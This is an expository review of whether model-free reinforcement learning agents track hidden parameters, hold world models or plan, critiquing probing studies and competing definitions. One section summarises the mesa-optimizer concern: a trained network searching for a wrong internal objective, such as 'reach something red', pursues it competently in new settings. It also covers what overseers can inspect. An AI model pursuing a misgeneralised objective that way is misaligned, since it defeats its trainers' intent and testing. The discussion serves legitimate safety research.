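# From Decodable Beliefs to World Models and Planning in Model-Free Agents

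## What it means to estimate, to model and to plan

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. This function is now usually a neural network.

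When researchers train policies in simulators whose physics or floor plan changes between episodes, they can often decode estimates of things no sensor measured, such as friction, an object's mass or a building's layout, from the network's memory. Some authors take this as a sign that the policy has a model of its world, or even that it plans ahead. Others think the findings support much less. They disagree partly about what happens inside the networks and partly because they use the words "model" and "plan" to mean quite different things.

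Most of the policies in question come from model-free training. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines model-free agents in the usual way, as agents that improve purely through trial and error, without learning an explicit representation of the environment's dynamics (the rule that takes a state and an action to the next state). Model-based agents do learn such a rule. "Model-free" describes the training procedure, which neither gives the agent a predictive model nor teaches it to build one, so an agent trained this way may or may not have formed something like a model inside its network.

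### A robot on an unknown floor

A wheeled robot has to cross a hall and stop on a painted mark. It stops by locking its wheels and sliding a distance of $v^2/2\mu g$, where $v$ is its speed when the wheels lock, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, it slides about 1 metre on a waxed floor ($\mu = 0.2$) and about 34 centimetres on a rubbery one ($\mu = 0.6$). It has a camera and a speedometer but no friction sensor. Friction here is a hidden parameter, a fact about the environment that the agent does not observe directly and that varies between training episodes.

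The robot can still find out which floor it is on by braking briefly. Suppose the two floors are equally likely, and after a tenth of a second of braking a noisy speedometer shows a drop of 0.3 metres per second. The true drop would be about 0.2 on wax and 0.6 on rubber. If the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the odds are now roughly five to one in favour of wax. These odds express a belief, which is an estimate of, or a probability distribution over, the present state and the hidden parameters given everything observed so far. It is written $P(s_t, \mu \mid h_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\mu$ stands for the hidden parameters, and $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions. A belief describes how things are now, not what would happen if the robot locked its wheels.

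To get a policy that copes with many floors, engineers use domain randomization: the simulator redraws the hidden parameters at the start of every episode, and the agent trains across the whole spread. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm this way to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of every link in the arm, the mass and friction of the puck, and the height of the table. Physical properties like these stayed fixed for the episode, while sensor noise and the time between actions varied from step to step. Training then maximizes an average over worlds,

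$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho_\mu}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, \mu)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\Big]\Big],$$

where $\mu$ now stands for the whole list of parameters, $\rho_\mu$ for the distribution the simulator draws them from, $\tau$ for an episode of $T$ steps under the policy $\pi$, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The same scheme covers layouts. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes an environment, for example one particular home or office, that stays fixed within an episode and may differ in the next, so that the agent has to infer what it needs from its history.

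An agent needs memory to infer anything from history. Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next, so its action depends on the current observation, the goal, and a learned summary of past states and actions. They did not specify that the summary should include friction. They argued that the memory gives the network a way to work out the dynamics without anyone listing the relevant parameters by hand.

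Training on random floors doesn't guarantee that a policy learns to estimate friction. A policy with no memory learns a compromise, such as braking early on every floor and creeping up to the mark. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) criticizes domain randomization because it tends to produce overly conservative policies like this when the range of conditions is wide. An experimenter therefore has to check whether a given policy is estimating friction or just braking cautiously.

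### Reading a network's memory

The standard tool for checking is a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. For the braking robot, the experimenter freezes the trained policy, runs it on a few thousand random floors, and records the memory vector $z$ along with the true friction, which the simulator provides. The experimenter then uses ordinary regression to find the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that bring $w \cdot z + b$ as close as possible to the friction. If the fitted formula also works on floors left out of the fitting, the memory contains information about the friction in a simple form. The probe's simplicity matters because a powerful probe might do the inference itself.

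A probe's good score can still mean very little, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes how this happens. The quantity may already be in the input. If the robot had a slip sensor, for example, friction could be read from the raw observations, so finding it in the memory would not show that the agent had learned to estimate it. Fitting the same kind of probe to the input and seeing how much worse it does tests for this. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) includes such a baseline in its study of a puzzle-playing agent. The task may also ask for the quantity directly, in which case the network will almost automatically represent it.

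The more serious problem is that the network may never use the information a probe decodes. Li and colleagues imagine a memory split into two halves, where one half holds the friction estimate and the rest of the network connects only to the other. A probe would score perfectly, but the estimate would have no effect on the robot's actions. Byrd and colleagues report a somewhat similar result from agents tested on five control tasks with hidden friction, mass or motor strength. One variant had an added training signal for decoding the hidden parameter, but did not pass the decoded value to the networks that choose actions. It averaged a score of about 442, no better than the unmodified agent's 473. The full system, which passes the estimate on, averaged 669.

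To test whether a network uses the information in its internal activity, the experimenter needs an intervention, a change to that activity made to see its effect. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when that neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one. The equivalent test for the robot would be to push its memory towards "slippery" while the robot drives on rubber, and see whether the robot brakes too early.

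Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that in probing, the experimenter supplies the labels and trains the probe, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or in the two together. Baselines and interventions reduce this worry but don't remove it, since the experimenter still chose what to look for.

### Four claims

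When someone writes that a policy "has a world model" or "plans", they could be making any of four claims, each attributing more to the agent than the one before.

1. Tracking: the agent holds an estimate of a present quantity. The robot's memory contains the friction of this floor.
2. Recovery: an outsider can reconstruct a predictive world model from the agent. A predictive world model is a function that gives the next state for any state and any action, including actions the agent does not take. If an outside procedure can rebuild one from the agent's policy, or from its values (its scores for how much future reward to expect), the agent has a recoverable model, whether or not it computes with it.
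3. Prediction: the agent itself computes predictions at run time. Somewhere in the robot's network, while it drives, there is activity that stands for where or how fast it will be a moment from now.
4. Lookahead: the agent predicts the outcomes of several candidate actions, compares them, and acts on the comparison. The robot works out where it would come to rest if it locked its wheels now, or a tenth of a second later, or two tenths, and goes with whichever lands it closest to the mark. Other names for this are decision-time planning and internal search.

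The alternative to lookahead is a reactive policy, which maps the current belief directly to an action without comparing predicted outcomes. A reactive policy can still perform well. For example, a reactive robot with a good friction estimate can stop on the mark every time.

None of these claims implies the next, and tracking without recovery is one example. Suppose the robot's memory holds an accurate friction estimate, but the policy uses it only to choose between walking pace below 0.3 and full speed above 0.3. The robot always stops by rolling into a padded rail. A probe would find the estimate, and an intervention would confirm that the robot uses it. But an outsider who studied the robot's choices for a year would learn the threshold and nothing about how far locked wheels slide.

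Suppose the robot has instead learned a braking habit that locks its wheels at the right distance for every speed and floor. An outsider could ask it to stop at many marks from many speeds, note where the wheels lock, and work out the sliding distance each time. This would recover part of a predictive model from behaviour alone. The robot, though, may only be matching its speed, its friction estimate and the distance to the mark against a pattern learned in training, without predicting how far it will slide. Richens and colleagues prove that a model can be recovered from any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, but they are clear that their theorem does not show the agent using that model to plan.

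The gap between prediction and lookahead gets less attention. A good way to estimate friction is to predict the next speedometer reading from the current braking force, compare it with the real reading, and use the difference to correct the estimate. A robot that does this runs a small forward model at every step, so the prediction claim is true of it. But it does no lookahead, because it only makes predictions for the action it is already taking and never for alternatives.

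Lookahead requires prediction, but an agent can predict well and still choose badly. Its choices may then reveal little of what it has learned. Richens and colleagues concede that their recovery procedure could miss such knowledge even where a probe might find it.

### Planning in training and planning at run time

There is another complication, which is that an agent can compare imagined outcomes thoroughly during training and never do it again.

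*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, a 2025 paper on planning in large action spaces, distinguishes planning from reinforcement learning. Planning uses a model, which gives reversible access to the environment. An agent can try an action from a state, note the result, then go back and try another. The real environment may not allow this, because some actions can't be undone. Planning works out what to do from the current state and discards the answer after acting on it, while reinforcement learning builds up a solution for all states and keeps it.

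Dreamer agents first learn a model of the dynamics, then train a policy on trajectories that the model generates. Once trained, they choose actions by running only the policy network. DreamerV2, the subject of *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), learns its behaviour purely inside the model, simulating 2,500 trajectories in parallel on one graphics card. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies this as "background planning" and contrasts it with the model predictive control used by Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet. PlaNet used its model to search for a good sequence of actions, carried out the first one, then searched again. The survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) draws the same contrast between training a policy in imagination and planning at each step.

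PrivilegedDreamer, Byrd and colleagues' system, closely resembles the braking robot. In one of its tasks, it controls a simulated walker on a floor whose friction varies between 0.05 and 4.5. One module explicitly estimates the hidden parameter, here the friction, and another is a learned model of the dynamics, conditioned on that estimate. But an actor network chooses each action from the current state and the estimate, so PrivilegedDreamer is a model-based agent with a reactive policy.

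MuZero plans at run time. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and returns the next hidden state and the expected reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns a suggested policy and a value. To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search that applies these functions repeatedly to simulate many possible futures, exploring the promising ones more. It then picks each action with a probability that depends on how often the search visited it. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in the board games and 50 in the Atari video games. We can tell that MuZero looks ahead without using a probe, because its program explicitly compares possible futures.

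Even here, it's hard to tell from performance how much looking ahead contributes. In Go, MuZero played about as well as a search that used the true rules, even when Schrittwieser and colleagues raised its search time from the roughly 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero still did well there with a single simulation, which amounts to playing straight from the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the raw policy had internalized the benefits of search by the end of training. When they replaced the search-based training with a model-free method on Ms. Pacman, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score, which fits the idea that much of the value of search came from producing a better policy.

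Someone judging an agent from outside may not be able to tell why it plays well in a game that seems to need foresight. The agent could be looking ahead as it plays, it could have a reactive policy that absorbed the results of a lot of earlier lookahead, or, in principle, it could have learned by model-free trial and error alone, with no explicit lookahead at any stage. Most of the disputed cases are of this last kind. Bush and colleagues sort agents by whether engineers built in a model and whether they built in a search procedure. AlphaZero was given the rules of its games and MuZero had to learn a model, but both have a built-in search procedure. The agent Bush and colleagues study has neither built in, so if it plans, it uses mechanisms that developed during training.

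### Published definitions, and the disputes they decide

The literature does not agree on what "world model" means. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a vision researcher who judges a world model by how good its generated images look and a reinforcement learning practitioner who judges it by whether it improves performance, so their claims of progress cannot be compared. Zhu finds the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Under that definition, the robot's friction estimate is already a world model, and to show that an agent has one, it is enough to establish the tracking claim.

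Richens and colleagues want much more. For them a world model is an approximation $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the environment's transition function, the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with the error bounded:

$$|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon.$$

They distinguish this from using the term for representations of the state alone, and cite as an example of that use an earlier paper, led by Kenneth Li, on a network that tracks the board in Othello. Their choice makes sense given their interest in planning, since you can plan with a transition function but not with a friction coefficient alone.

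Li and colleagues say a network contains a world model if some simple function maps its internal activations to a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. To rule out trivial cases, they ask whether the model is learned, meaning it can't be read just as easily from the input, and emergent, meaning it can't be read just as easily from the output. They call it causal if it also affects what the network does. Their definition doesn't require the network to simulate the results of actions, and they leave simulation to future work.

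Bush and colleagues define planning but not world models. On their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of potential future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement because it would automatically rule out model-free agents, without any investigation. Their definition comes very close to the lookahead claim, and they use it to argue that a model-free agent plans in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

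Applying the definitions to the same four systems gives some odd results:

| System | World model, per Richens and colleagues | World model, per Li and colleagues | Planning, per Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that brakes reactively on a learned friction estimate | Not on the strength of the estimate | Yes | No |
| Lookup table that gives the next tic-tac-toe board | Yes | No | No |
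| Dreamer-type agent | Yes, if its learned dynamics are accurate | Not necessarily | No |
| MuZero | Not guaranteed | Not necessarily | Yes |

Li and colleagues give the tic-tac-toe program as an example, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. But the table predicts every next state without error, which is all the formula above requires. So neither definition of a world model is simply a stricter version of the other.

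Read literally, neither definition guarantees that MuZero has a world model, even though it is the textbook case of an agent that plans with a learned model and Richens and colleagues list it among the explicitly model-based designs. Its training requires the hidden states only to give the right rewards, values and policies, not to match the real state of the environment.

Much of the argument over model-free agents is about definitions. One researcher may report that a policy trained on random floors "contains a world model" because friction can be read from its memory, and another may reply that it doesn't because nothing in the network predicts anything. Both can be right about the network, since they mean different things by "world model". But finding out whether the robot's network compares braking points before it brakes takes an experiment. Hidden friction adds a further difficulty,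 because the proof by Richens and colleagues covers only environments the agent observes fully. They say it is not clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

### Why the distinction matters for safety

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, tie an influential safety concern to internal search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not make a system an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. The paper calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches with may differ from the one the programmers trained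 it on.

Their example is a maze in which every door during training is red. An agent rewarded for reaching doors could learn the objective "reach something red", and nobody would notice during training, because both objectives lead to the same actions there. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

A policy with the wrong goal is likely to fail differently if it looks ahead. A reactive policy relies on habits that served that goal in training. In unfamiliar surroundings those habits may stop working together, and the robot may bump into a wall or drive in circles. A policy that compares predicted outcomes can work out a route to the wrong goal that never came up in training, including one that no tester thought to check. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to pursue its own objective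 more robustly when conditions change, because it computes its behaviour directly from that objective.

This is only an expectation, and they note that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives. A reactive policy trained on enough varied mazes could presumably pursue red objects quite well, and a poor searcher with a bad model could perform as badly as any set of habits.

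An overseer can also do different things depending on which of the four claims holds. If the tracking claim holds, a probe can show when the robot has mistaken wax for rubber, but not what it will do as a result. Richens and colleagues suggest that a recoverable model might help in checking whether a proposed action is safe. But their method recovers an approximation of how the environment behaves, which is not necessarily the model, if any, that the agent uses to generate its actions. If the agent looks ahead, the network must represent the predicted outcomes before it produces the action, so an overseer can search for them and perhaps intervene. A purely reactive policy has no such intermediate step, so the overseer can only test it in as many halls as possible.

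## Probing studies that read friction, mass, maps and future events from memory

### Physical parameters in robot memories

The best-known attempt to read hidden physics out of a policy's memory is *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand, then ran it on a real hand. An ordinary solver program worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy only had to flip the cube and turn its faces as instructed, without dropping it. Even so, the best version completed a full 43-step scramble in only two of ten real trials. The policy's network was an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network. Between episodes the simulator varied the cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and many other parameters, over ranges that widened as training went on.

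To find out what the LSTM's memory held, Akkaya and colleagues recorded its internal state at four moments, from the first time step to about ten seconds in. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer of 64 units to classify each parameter as above or below its average, and tested it on simulated worlds with newly drawn values. At the first step, the probe did no better than chance. Its accuracy for the cube's size passed 80% within seconds, but its accuracy for the cube's mass stayed at 50 to 60%, barely above chance. They suggest that the policy stores what matters for the task, since extra size changes the difficulty of turning a face more than extra weight does. A policy trained to reorient a plain block stored more information about mass, which they attribute to its tossing the block to flip it.

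Even the size estimate is coarse. A finer version of the test divided the range of sizes into eight equal bins, so a blind guess has an entropy of 3 bits. The probe's uncertainty dropped by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and then levelled off, which is roughly like narrowing eight equally likely sizes to four.

They compared the probe only with random guessing. The policy's input includes the fingertip positions, and fingers gripping a large cube sit farther apart, so a single input may already contain some information about size. A probe on the raw input would have tested this. Accuracy also rose from 68% to 83% across four block policies trained with increasingly wide randomization, which they took as evidence that variety in training produces the estimates. But the policies with wider randomization also trained for longer (0.64 days for the narrowest, nearly 14 days for the third),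 so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

There is better evidence that the hand uses its memory. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than the roughly 4 seconds per flip that the policy eventually reached. When the experimenters wiped the memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips, the next flip was slower again, and then the policy recovered. When they changed the physics but left the memory alone, the policy failed more often than after a wipe, as expected if it was still acting on an outdated estimate. But a wipe erases everything in memory, so the slowdown shows only that the policy relies on something stored there, which may or may not be the size estimate that the probe found.

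Akkaya and colleagues call their finding "emergent meta-learning", which they define as the policy updating its belief about the transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A belief about that whole function would be a predictive world model, but the probes decode only four numbers, one of them badly. The results support the tracking claim well for cube size, but no further.

Some later robots are trained explicitly to make this estimate. *LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026), short for Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics, presents a controller for a four-legged robot that walks along narrow beams while carrying an unknown load. The controller was trained in simulation with zero to eight one-kilogram items stacked at random in a basket on the robot's back, and with varying foot friction. Two recurrent networks read the same history of joint and body movements. Reinforcement learning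 trains one of them along with the rest of the policy, and it outputs six numbers with no assigned meaning. The other learns from the simulator's true values to estimate how the load has changed the torso's mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia. The policy receives both outputs. On hardware, the robot crossed a 10-centimetre beam with 6 kilograms on one side.

A probe would find the payload in LOAD because Ren and colleagues trained the controller to estimate it. The payload estimator is more or less a built-in probe. The comparison of variants is more informative. The version with both networks performed nearly as well as one that received the true inertial values, so the payload estimate works well. But the six unlabelled numbers improved the crossings even when the policy had the true values, so the memory trained by reward must have carried something useful besides the load, perhaps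 foot friction.

Payloads heavier than any in training exposed limits in both the estimates and the walking, and Ren and colleagues conclude that accurate information about the dynamics does not guarantee that a policy will extrapolate. This is weak evidence that the policy is reactive. A reactive policy can estimate an unfamiliar load correctly and still lack a learned response to it, but a planner with a poor model would struggle too. LOAD satisfies the tracking claim by construction, but it has no mechanism for comparing candidate steps before taking one.

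### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Decoding a floor plan from an agent's memory is more interesting than decoding a friction coefficient, because a floor plan supplies much of a predictive world model. If you know where the walls are and how far one step takes you, you can work out where any sequence of steps would lead.

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents in simulated copies of real buildings to reach a point given as coordinates relative to the start. The agents received their own position and heading, and the goal, but no camera image or touch signal. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. They earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping at it. Training ran for about 2 billion steps across 483 scanned scenes, and the tests used 18 scenes that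 the agents had never entered.

The blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. They averaged 62.9% on a path-efficiency score that is 100% for the shortest possible path and zero for a failure. An agent with a depth camera scored 83%. Wijmans and colleagues also compared the agents with a simple program they wrote that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. They told the program at every wall whether left or right was the better choice. It always reached the goal but scored only 46% for efficiency.

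Agents with no memory almost never succeeded. When the experimenters restarted the LSTM from only its most recent observations, performance improved as they included more observations, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. Variety in training also mattered, since an agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates memorized the shortest paths and succeeded every time there but never anywhere else.

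The first probe tested for collisions. The agent has no bump sensor, but it could infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position barely changes. A linear probe on the memory classified whether the last action caused a collision with 98% accuracy, and just 10 of the 3,072 memory units were enough for 96%. The reported baseline was 50%, the score for random guessing. A fairer baseline would be the score for always giving the more common answer, which could be well above 50%. Detecting a collision also requires only one step of memory.

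In the main experiment, an explorer agent found its way from a start to a goal. The experimenters then copied its final memory into a follower, an agent with the same design trained to start from such memories, and sent the follower from the same start to the same goal. The follower's paths scored 85.0% for efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the explorer's.

That gap overstates how much the memory helps. A follower that started with an empty memory also beat the explorer, partly because the test dropped the 5% of episodes in which the explorer had failed. Starting with the trained memory instead of an empty one improved the follower's score by about 13 points. A memory produced by an untrained network moved along the same route gave no benefit, so the useful content comes from learning rather than from the LSTM's structure.

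The follower improved on the explorer mainly by skipping detours. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 of the explorer's episodes by hand and found that 62% contained at least one loop, averaging about 8 metres. The follower also crossed floor the explorer had never touched, for example by cutting diagonally across a room. In episodes where the explorer had been inefficient, the follower's path was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point of the explorer's, only a little more than one forward step. The memory worked equally well for the return journey. A follower trained to work without its position sensor could still often complete trips of up to 5 metres.

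Finally, they trained a larger decoder to draw the floor plan from the explorer's memory, covering only the area within 2.5 metres of its route. The drawings overlapped with the true plan by 32.5% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area), against 12.5% using an untrained network's memory. When the explorer had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, even in places the explorer had never visited. But the decoder had trained on many buildings, and Wijmans and colleagues accept that such guesses required general knowledge of how buildings look. This is the worry Richens and colleagues raised about probing, that part of the model may be in the probe.

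They repeated the map decoding on an agent with a depth camera, with mixed results. The untrained memory scored slightly higher on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained memory scored higher on a measure that weights free and blocked space equally (61.8% against 53.1%). They suspect that richer sensing allows simpler strategies, so the agent has less need for a map. Most real robots have cameras, so it's unclear how far the earlier finding applies to them.

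Wijmans and colleagues conclude that blind agents "learn to build and use implicit map-like representations". The evidence supports a strong version of the tracking claim, because the memory holds a rough layout accurate enough for another agent to find shorter routes. It also comes close to supporting the recovery claim, although the map comes from the memory rather than the policy or its values, and overlaps with only a third of the true map. The evidence does not show lookahead. The second agent could have learned in training which way to head from a given memory and position, without comparing any routes, and Wijmans and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism.

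### Beliefs in value networks

Cube sizes and floor plans are single facts. In theory, an agent that can't see everything should go further and keep a full probability distribution over the possible states. The exact rule for updating that belief $b$ after taking action $a$ and seeing observation $o'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s')\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'')\sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

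The sum over $s$ applies the dynamics $T$ to the old belief to predict the next state. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, asked whether recurrent networks develop something like this belief without being trained to. They trained the networks only to estimate the future reward of each action, given the history. They used small mazes, where Bayes' rule gives the exact belief, and hiking tasks with continuous positions, where they approximated the belief with a set of sampled states.

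They estimated the mutual information between the belief and the network's hidden state, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, instead of training a probe to reproduce the belief. Mutual information captures any kind of dependence, so they did not have to choose the form of a probe. They report that it rose during training, that agents with higher mutual information earned more reward, and that information about variables irrelevant to the task declined.

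High mutual information with the belief doesn't show that a network is doing inference. The belief is a function of the history, so a network that simply stored its whole history would also score high. The decline for irrelevant variables is therefore the most valuable of the three results, since it suggests that the networks were discarding what they didn't need. Lambrechts and colleagues make the careful claim that the hidden states reproduce a statistic correlated with the relevant part of the belief. The exact rule contains the dynamics $T$ but applies $T$ only to the action already taken, and the theory in the next section explains why tracking of this kind needs no lookahead.

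### Decoding events that have not happened yet

Raiman and colleagues went much further in their choice of title. OpenAI Five was a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and it beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Five LSTMs, one per character, learned by playing against current and past versions of themselves. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained decoders on the LSTM states to predict coming events, such as the team destroying a particular tower. The decoder's target at time $t$ was

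$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$. The target climbs towards 1 as the event approaches. At the system's rate of about 7.5 steps per second, an event one minute away has a target of about 0.6.

They tested decoders from different stages of training on 1,000 games. Later versions of the agent gave better and earlier predictions. They concluded from this, and from the games against the champions, that OpenAI Five was "planning future objectives 30-90 seconds ahead of time".

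The comparison between training stages doesn't support that conclusion, because better players may just be easier to predict. The study also didn't include a decoder trained on the visible state of the game, and a spectator who sees five characters walking towards a tower can predict an attack on it too. The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy and when the agent's own character was about to die. In one sequence, the decoder forecast a death and the character narrowly escaped. Presumably the agent was not planning to die or to lose its own towers, so an event can be decodable without being part of the agent's plan.

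There is a general reason why the future shows up in the memory of a policy that never looks ahead. Suppose a policy $\pi$ reacts only to the present state. The next state is then $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, \pi(s_t))$. Once training has fixed $\pi$, the action drops out of the formula, leaving a function $F$ of the state alone, and

$$s_{t+k} = F^k(s_t),$$

where $F^k$ means applying $F$ $k$ times. The present state determines the future, so a probe that can read the present state can learn from examples what usually follows it. If the environment is random, the probe learns the likely outcomes instead.

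The braking robot makes this concrete. Say it is 10 metres from its mark on the waxed floor, moving at 2 metres per second, and has learned the habit of locking its wheels at the right distance. It will lock them in

$$\frac{d - v^2/2\mu g}{v} = \frac{10 - 1}{2} \approx 4.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

The robot's memory holds the distance $d$, the speed $v$ and the friction $\mu$, because the habit depends on them. A flexible enough probe could therefore calculate the braking time 4.5 seconds in advance by doing the subtraction and division itself, although nothing in the robot has calculated it.

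In the blind navigation agents, this kind of decoding fails at longer ranges. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict the agent's position some steps ahead, and compared them with decoders given a memory from a different episode. At 10 steps ahead, the decoders given the real memory did better. Over longer ranges they were no better in absolute error and worse in relative error, mostly because they failed to predict the agent turning back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent trained to reach the goal quickly wouldn't take a route if it could predict having to turn back. In the terms above, the future position depends on walls the agent hasn't found yet, so the memory doesn't contain enough of the state.

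A more recent paper, *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar leap with a robot model. OpenVLA is a network with 7 billion parameters that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the movement of a robot arm. The abstract describes OpenVLA as trained with policy-based reinforcement learning and concludes that such training can produce an implicit world model. But in the background section, the researchers say it learned by behavioural cloning, which they count as a special case of reinforcement learning. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, without reward or trial and error. OpenVLA's internal representations therefore aren't evidence about what model-free reinforcement learning produces.

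Molinari and colleagues probed more carefully than the OpenAI Five study did. They trained probes to predict how the network's encoding of the camera image, $e_t$, would change over the next $K$ time steps, that is, $e_{t+K} - e_t$. They chose the change as the target because consecutive images are nearly identical, which would make predicting the next image trivially easy. The data came from 400 episodes of robot-arm tasks. The best probes on the internal activations explained between 9% and 18% of the variance one step ahead, and between 52% and 67% thirty steps ahead. In every case they beat probes trained on the image encoding alone, which is the paper's main argument that the knowledge is in the network and not the probe.

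This argument has a few problems. In 12 of the 16 combinations of task set and time range, the best probe was a "joint" one that received the image encoding as well as the activations, so it had more information than the baseline. More importantly, a network trained to output the arm's next movement may well represent that movement in its activations, and knowing the movement helps to predict the next image. Probes on the image encoding plus the chosen action would test this explanation. Molinari and colleagues say that their baseline establishes a causal link, but that would require an intervention, and they acknowledge that their method of averaging over the image ruled interventions out.

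Their theoretical argument has the same limit. They define the dynamics as $e_{t+1} = F(e_t)$ for a fixed policy, as in the reactive case above, and prove that a linear function of enough suitable features can predict the future of such a system as accurately as you like. The theorem holds for any features that meet its conditions, whether or not the system that produced them predicts anything. Because $F$ doesn't take the action as an input, the probes can't show what would happen if the arm did something else. The results are equally consistent with a network that predicts its own next few seconds and one that only tracks the scene and its own next move. They don't provide a predictive world model as Richens and colleagues define it.

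Decoding a future event from an agent's memory is more informative when the experimenter knows how well the agent's visible behaviour already predicts that event. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in simulated fruit flies. The study starts from recordings of real flies walking on a ball in the dark, in which activity in one small brain region weakly predicted, 8 to 15 seconds ahead, whether a fly would turn left or right. Kutscher and colleagues trained recurrent policies to control a simulated fly body using 20 different learning signals, none of them an external reward. Every tenth of a second, the policy chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming.

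They then predicted the direction of future turns over the same 8 to 15 second window, once from the network's activity and once from the fly's movements alone. They use the ratio of the two accuracies in real flies as a benchmark that a good model should match. The best match came from DIAYN, a method that trains a set of distinguishable "skills". Some other agents moved predictably but lacked the flies' internal signal, so an agent can behave predictably without having a predictive internal state.

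This design is better than that of the OpenAI Five study, and the claim is more modest. The paper says that "representations of future action" can emerge without an external reward, and does not call this planning. Even a signal that beats the behavioural baseline could be a slow drift in the fly's tendency to turn one way, which would predict a turn long before anything had selected it. DIAYN may also introduce an artefact, because its policy receives a label for the current skill as an input and different skills turn with different biases. If the decoder was fitted across several skills, part of what it read could be the label.

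None of these studies of future events changed the decoded plan to see whether the behaviour followed. Bush and colleagues did so in Sokoban, and a later section covers that experiment.

### A state that is decodable while control stays poor

Each comparison in these studies rules out a different way a probe can mislead, but most of the studies included only one or two. Allchin (2026) ran more of them in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, using a task simple enough to calculate the best possible play. The table lists the comparisons and some of the researchers who have used them.

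| Comparison | Misleading explanation it tests for | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | One answer is much more frequent than the others | Allchin |
| Same probe on the network's input | The quantity was already visible | Molinari and colleagues; Bush and colleagues |
| Same probe on an untrained network's memory | Any recurrent network would retain it | Wijmans and colleagues |
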